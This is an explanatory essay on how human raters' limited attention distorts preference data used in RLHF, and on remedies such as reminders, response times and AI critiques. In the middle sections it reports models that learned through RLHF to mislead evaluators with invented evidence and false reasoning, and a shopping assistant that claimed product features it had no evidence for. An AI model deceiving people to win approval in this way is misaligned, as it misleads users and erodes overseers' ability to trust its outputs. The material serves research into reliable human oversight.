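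People may not take in much even of the answer they choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these 200 swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

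This experiment doesn't measure how often raters choose the wrong answer. Participants no longer had the two answers side by side, and some may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. But someone who chose an answer for a firm reason should find it odd to be shown one that doesn't fit that reason.

Developers may not notice when labels are wrong. Wu trained two reward models after reversing some labels at random. Random reversals weaken the link between labels and true differences, much as a lower attention multiplier does. Reversing 10 percent of the labels made the smaller model only 0.9 points less accurate at predicting choices. Reversing about 16 percent halved the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers. For the larger model, halving that gap took reversing 33 percent.

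It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its ranking of 40 percent of pairs, compared with 23 percent when he reversed the 30 percent with the largest gaps. Pairs with hidden differences have small gaps, so labeling mistakes are most likely on the pairs where they change the model's rankings most.

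### What training does with missed errors

Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores well, and an error that raters miss doesn't lower the score. If raters missed errors only at random, the chatbot would still improve, but more slowly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

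For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models trained on human judgements, one on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on judgements of answers to this kind of question. For programs, they had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
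|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). In the second, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

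Hurried labels can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose judgements were used to build the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Training against that model still made wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry.

Part of this could happen without any misleading arguments. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and half are hidden, and evaluators catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the hidden ones, or 50 percent overall. If training removes all the obvious errors and none of the hidden ones, equally careful evaluators will catch only 10 percent of those that remain. Wen and colleagues did find that the trained model made fewer of the programming errors that people usually look for. But its answers to questions also contained invented evidence and subtly false reasoning, which goes beyond removing obvious mistakes.

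The models were from 2023 and small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, because it requires only that the reward depend on evaluators' approval and that evaluators miss some errors.

### Values that are expensive to check

The values most at risk are those whose violations take effort to detect. A rater can quickly see whether an answer is fluent, confident and well laid out. Checking whether it is true takes longer, and the answer's effects on someone's health or savings may not appear for years. Xing's examples are a plan that seems helpful but creates long-run risks, and an answer that does what the user literally asked but not what they meant.

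We can see the effect by giving each feature its own attention multiplier, a small extension of Xing's model. Suppose a summary's value is its polish plus its accuracy, and the multipliers are 1 for polish and 0.1 for accuracy:

| Summary | Polish | Accuracy | True value | Value reflected in the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neat but wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain but accurate | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |

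Raters choose the neat summary 62 percent of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will weight one unit of polish as heavily as almost ten units of accuracy. A developer who treated those weights as people's values would conclude that tenants hardly care whether a summary of their lease is accurate, when in fact they couldn't tell whether it was.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the user can't check at all. A shopping assistant based on the model Llama-3-8b advised simulated customers who could see only the prices of three products. Liang and colleagues compared how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction:

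| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the facts. Training seemed to have left these largely intact but changed what the model told customers. Honesty about a product matters a great deal to someone about to buy it, but a reward based on the customer's satisfaction before the purchase arrives can't reflect that.

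Judgements about harm are also vulnerable, because many raters have no settled view of what is harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistent raters' answers leaned in particular directions, whereas removing random noise would mostly have left the majorities unchanged. Inconsistency has several causes, though, and a rater who reads carefully may still have no opinion to report.

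Reward models sometimes fail to reflect qualities that people notice and value. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that scored a vague, wide-ranging answer above one with specific technical details, although most human evaluators preferred the detailed answer. The evaluators had noticed the difference and cared about it, so more attentive raters would not necessarily have corrected those scores.

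## Drawing attention to what people miss, and measuring it

When votes on two answers split evenly, the votes alone can't show whether the answers are equally good or the raters missed the difference. An observer needs other evidence to find out. But a question or a reminder can change what raters notice, so the observer also has to check whether collecting the evidence changed the result.

### Lists, random order and direct questions

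The simplest way to draw attention to options is to list them. The states survey did this in its ratings question, so nobody could forget a listed state. Lists work less well as they get longer, because someone given fifty names may read a dozen and stop. A list also shows only people's choices when they have it. To learn how often people think of an option unprompted, an observer could give the list to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' answers.

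Putting the list in random order stops any option from always having the best place, but it spreads inattention evenly instead of removing it. Suppose each reader of a long, randomly ordered list has a 0.3 probability of considering novel A and, independently, the same probability of considering novel B. Readers who consider both prefer A by 4 to 1, and readers who consider only one of them borrow that one. Then 28.2 percent of readers borrow A and 22.8 percent borrow B. Loans rank the two novels correctly, but they make a preference of 4 to 1 look like one of 1.2 to 1. The librarian could correct this by recording where each novel appeared and how quickly loans drop off down the list.

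It is easy to ask people what they considered, as Morris and colleagues did in their experiment on foods. The question has to come after the choice, since asking a reader whether she considered novel A makes her consider it. By then she may have forgotten, or she may give a neat explanation for a choice she made for other reasons. Participants in Wu's experiment did not report some of the answers that had been swapped, which suggests that people's accounts of even recent choices can be unreliable. Even an accurate list of the options she considered would not show which of their features affected her choice.

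### Choices between sums of money

Measuring which features people neglect requires knowing how they would choose if they considered every feature. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) made this possible by giving every feature a known monetary value. The 590 participants each made 80 choices between two options, and one randomly selected choice determined their bonus.

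Option A was a sure amount, averaging about 40 cents, plus a lottery that paid one or two dollars if five dice added up to 12 or less. Option B consisted of some pennies, nickels and dimes and three coloured boxes. At the start, participants had ranked three possible colours for each box. A box in their favourite colour was worth 20 cents, one in their second choice 10 cents, and one in their last choice nothing. The values were easy to remember, and at the end 74 percent of participants correctly gave the value of every coin and every colour.

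A participant who gave everything its full weight would respond equally to an extra ten cents wherever it appeared. Actual participants did not:

| Where the extra ten cents appears | Rise in the chance of choosing that option |
|---|---|
| Sure amount in option A | 12.8 points |
| Coins in option B | 9.6 points |
| Boxes in option B | 4.5 points |
| Lottery in option A | 1.4 points |
| Anywhere, with full attention | About 13 points |

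Participants responded 25 to 89 percent less strongly to the other three features than to the sure amount. For the lottery, ten cents means ten cents of average winnings, calculated from each participant's own estimate of the odds. The pattern was similar among participants who knew every value, so not knowing the values doesn't explain it.

If people know how each feature changes, Conlon's model gives the relative strength of their responses to features k and j as

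$$\frac{\text{response to } k}{\text{response to } j} = \frac{v_k}{v_j} \times \frac{\theta_k}{\theta_j}$$

where v is how much the person values a unit of the feature and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much attention the feature gets. In ordinary data both ratios are unknown. Here a cent is worth a cent in any form, so the first ratio is 1 and the responses reveal the second.

The result is evidence against the standard theory of rational inattention, which implies that equal changes in payoff have equal effects on the log odds of a choice. The result also supports giving each feature its own attention multiplier, as in the example where raters noticed a summary's polish far more than its accuracy.

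### Reminders of what people already know

After 20 choices, most participants began to see a message about one feature of option B, such as a reminder that 12 pennies add 12 cents. Participants read in the instructions that a random draw decided which feature the message described, and that this feature was no more likely to matter than the others. They had to confirm that they understood this, so they probably didn't take the message as a recommendation.

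The reminder raised participants' response to the feature it described by 69 percent, and by 77 percent among those who already knew every value. Responses to the other features fell by about 10 percent, and because there were many of them, this cancelled about three-quarters of the gain. The reminders therefore mostly shifted attention from other features to the one described. The effect lasted after the reminder disappeared, but ended when a reminder about a different feature replaced it.

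Reminders also made option B more popular by 2.2 percentage points, although on average they were neither good nor bad news. If participants had assumed an average value for any feature they neglected, reminders would not have changed B's average popularity. They seem instead to have treated the feature as worth nothing, so noticing it made the option look better.

Neglect of this kind can reverse the result of an experiment. Participants thought on average that they had a 27 percent chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was about 10 percent. For the last 20 choices, Conlon showed a random third of them a message with the true odds. The odds were worse than most of them had thought, yet the group chose the lottery option 5.1 points more often than people who saw no message. A message that mentioned the lottery without the odds raised demand by 9.1 points. Learning the odds therefore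 lowered demand by about 4 points, but the reminder that the lottery existed raised it by more. A researcher who saw only the 5.1-point rise could conclude that people prefer worse odds.

Asking participants about their choices would not have uncovered any of this. When Conlon asked them at the end to describe how they had decided, only seven of the 590 mentioned the messages.

### Drawing equal attention to each feature

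Economists often try to avoid such errors by giving information to both groups in an experiment and varying only what it says. Both groups then pay similar attention to the feature that the information describes. But this feature still gets more attention than the others, so the comparison between features is wrong. Conlon's data show how much the answer depends on which feature the researcher picks:

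| Reminders | Estimated value of a cent in boxes, compared with a cent in coins |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| About a coin | 31% |
| About a box | 147% |
| One experiment with each, combined | 110% |

The true figure is 100 percent. The last row is Conlon's remedy, which he calls parallel active control-group experiments. One group receives reminders about a box, and a second group receives reminders about a coin. The researcher measures how strongly each group's choices respond to the item it was reminded about, then divides the box response by the coin response to get the relative value. An extra ten cents changed choices by 13.3 points for the box and 12.1 for the coin, so the estimate was about 10.5 percent too high, which is within sampling error.

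The method assumes that both reminders raise attention to the same level, so that the two values of θ cancel. If a reminder raised attention to 0.9 for coins but only to 0.6 for boxes, the researcher would estimate the value of boxes at two-thirds of its true level. Conlon could check the assumption because he knew the true preferences, but researchers who need the method don't know them and so can't check it this way. The assumption may not hold exactly even in his experiment, since the error among participants who knew every value was close to statistically significant (p = 0.07).

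A developer could try this with the lease summaries by reminding some raters to check accuracy and others to check clarity. Equal attention would be harder to achieve than with Conlon's coins and boxes, which were in plain view and easy to value at a glance. A rater can judge clarity just by reading the summary, but to check the notice period she has to find the right clause in a thirty-page lease, and a one-line reminder may not persuade her to do it.

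### Slow and fast decisions

A developer can also record how long raters take, which requires no extra questions. The standard model in psychology is *drift-diffusion*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Let d be the difference in value between the two options and a the amount of evidence the person requires. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time T are

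$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the product ad grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again. Votes alone reveal only the product ad, so they can't separate a small difference that raters judged carefully from a larger one that they judged in a hurry. Once votes have fixed the product, the average time reveals the ratio a/d, and the two together determine both numbers. For example:

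| Raters | Difference d | Evidence required a | Votes for the better summary | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.25 |
| Hasty | 0.4 | 0.125 | 52.5% | 0.016 |

The votes are identical, but the hasty raters decide 16 times as fast. A slow even split suggests that raters compared the summaries carefully and found little difference in quality, while a fast one suggests that they decided before they had much evidence. In the second case, it would be worth asking for more careful judgements.

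Raters can also split evenly and respond slowly when the true difference is large. A conscientious rater may spend ten minutes comparing the wording of two summaries without ever thinking to check the notice period. The evidence she gathers reflects only what she notices. If that is a fraction θ of the true difference d, then θd replaces d in both formulas, and no combination of votes and times can separate θ from d. Response times can therefore help us detect haste, but not what a careful rater has overlooked.

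Xing used the experiment with tilted bars to examine what response times add. People took 2.2 seconds on average when both bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. One choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while one response time carried 0.035 bits. Even 0.035 bits is very little, because identifying which of the four gap sizes a person saw could take up to 2 bits.

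Xing concludes that response times give a developer enough information to tell a near-tie from a large gap that raters haven't resolved. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because both bars were in full view and larger gaps were easier to see. It didn't test a large difference that most people miss, such as the wrong notice period.

The experiment also tracked people's eyes. For a given gap, each extra second someone spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. That rise would turn an even chance into 71 percent, and is nearly as large as the effect of a one-step difference in angle. Looking at a bar may make people favour it, or people may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose. The experimenters didn't control where people looked, so we can't tell which from the data.

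Gaze is probably better evidence of what people ignored than of what they weighed. A rater who never looked at a paragraph almost certainly didn't consider it, but a rater who looked at the notice period may still not have compared it with the lease.

### Learning from response times

Several recent methods use response times to train reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a simple consequence of the two formulas. If a is 1 and each choice counts as +1 or −1, the difference in value equals the average choice divided by the average time. Their results imply the following for a single comparison that people repeat many times:

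| Difference in value | Choices of the better option | Comparisons needed without times, for each one needed with times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 34 |

When nearly everyone chooses the same option, more votes hardly help to tell a strong preference from a very strong one, but response times do, because people with a very strong preference decide faster. When votes are close to even, response times add almost nothing. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports the same pattern. Response times therefore help least on split votes, where a developer most wants to know whether raters missed something.

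*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the idea by learning the ratio of average choice to average time directly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends it to a reward model that must adapt to new people from a few of their choices. It proves that choices alone are not enough to adapt to everyone, and that response times remove this obstacle if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

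The evidence from real raters is less encouraging. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with the same decision model that the method assumes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried response times from people. Because some people are faster than others, its method compares times only within one rater's work and uses only their order. With simulated times, it matched the standard reward model using 61 to 83 percent of the data.

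The method performed poorly when it used times recorded from 227 people comparing chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were misleading because raters also had to grade each answer on several qualities and justify their choices.

Agreement among the four raters who judged each pair was a more useful signal of preference strength than asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear. Using agreement raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points, while using the raters' own answers raised it by only 0.6, which could be chance. But agreement can't reveal an error that all four raters miss.

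### Telling people which feature to check

A machine can tell people where to look instead of inferring afterwards what they missed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) develops a way to do this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people nearby. A robot that assumes the demonstrations reflect everything the person cares about will infer that distance from people doesn't matter.

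The method has four steps:

1. The robot uses an earlier technique to sort features into those that the person taught well, those that the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant to the task.
2. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the third hardly matters.
3. It shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing the pairs that should teach it the most. These mostly differ in the neglected features.
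4. It names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it when comparing the movements.

In simulations, the first three steps improved the robot's performance over a standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten questions in each task. Discarding the misleading lessons and naming the neglected feature each helped the robot recover the right goals, and doing both helped most. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

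Participants did not clearly prefer the version that named a feature. One was unsure how much to prioritize it over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. The simulations also suggest a drawback to naming a feature. When the person had neglected only one feature, naming it helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. If people judge the movements only by distance from the person, their answers contain no information about how much of that distance they would give up to keep the cup away from the laptop.

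The robot also interprets each answer as if the person had ignored every other feature. That may be wrong, because Conlon's reminders reduced responses to other features by only about a tenth. Explicitly asking people to focus on one feature probably has a larger effect, but some people will still choose a movement because it keeps the cup upright, and the robot will misread their answers.

The user study is a good test of whether people can communicate a goal more easily when they know what the robot is unsure about. It doesn't show that the method reveals people's own values, because the experimenters assigned participants four goals. They also supplied the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot sometimes listed a well-taught feature as neglected and then discarded good information.

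### Critiques written by an AI

People who rate a chatbot's answers could get similar help from a second AI system that reads both answers and points out their flaws. In Xing's model, a good critique raises the attention multiplier. Suppose one summary of the lease is better by 2 because the other has the wrong notice period, and a critique that mentions the mistake raises the multiplier from 0.05 to 0.5. The better summary's share of the votes would rise from 52.5 to 73 percent. The developer would then need 11 votes instead of about 1,080 to identify the better summary by majority vote with a 5 percent chance of error.

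This calculation assumes that the critic finds the error and that raters weigh it properly. Xing leaves the effect of AI assistance on human comparisons to future experiments, and results from related tasks suggest caution. With simple instructions, GPT-4o did no better than people on Findeis and colleagues' planted errors. A critic that misses the same errors as the raters doesn't help, although newer models should find more of them.

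Raters may also accept a critique without checking it, especially if objecting takes extra work, as the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* suggested. Training could make this worse if a developer rewards a critic for changing raters' minds, because the critic may learn to write persuasive criticism whether or not it is right. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

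### Whoever directs attention can steer the answer

Even a critic that makes only true statements can mislead raters by choosing which ones to make. Suppose the first summary has the wrong notice period, which lowers its value by 2, and the second leaves out a large fee, which lowers its value by 3. They are otherwise equal, so the first is better by 1. Raters give a flaw a multiplier of 1 if a critique mentions it and 0.05 if not:

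| The critique mentions | Votes for the first summary, which is better |
|---|---|
| Neither flaw | 51% |
| Only the notice period | 14% |
| Only the missing fee | 95% |
| Both flaws | 73% |

Someone who controls the critique can get almost any result from the same raters without saying anything false. Conlon's experiment shows this danger. His reminders contained only information that most participants already knew, but the estimated value of boxes still ranged from 31 to 147 percent of the true value.

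The objection is a good reason to distrust one-sided help, but it doesn't show that observers should leave attention alone. Without reminders, Conlon's participants valued boxes at only 53 percent of their true worth. They noticed the sure amount most, which was set apart in larger type, and the lottery least, which wasn't on the screen. Something always influences what people notice, and if nobody chooses it deliberately, it may be the page layout or a chatbot's confident prose.

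A developer can measure how much critiques influence raters by randomly varying which ones they see. Some raters could see a critique of the first summary, others a critique of the second, and others both. If the verdict depends heavily on which critiques raters see, the developer knows that raters have not yet weighed everything that matters to them. *Debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, helps balance the criticism because each side has a reason to point out flaws that the other leaves out.

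Showing both critiques may not be enough. In Conlon's experiment, a reminder about one feature eliminated the effect of the previous reminder about another, so a rater who reads ten criticisms in a row may give most weight to the last. Randomising their order would stop this from favouring the same answer every time, and keeping all the criticisms in view while the rater decides might reduce the extra weight on the last one.

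Balance also can't help with a flaw that nobody has found. Conlon could draw attention to each feature in turn because he had designed the options and knew all their features. A developer doesn't know all the features of a plan whose harmful effects would appear only years later. If neither critic mentions those effects, raters may reach the same verdict whichever critique they read first, and the developer may mistake that consistency for a well-informed preference.
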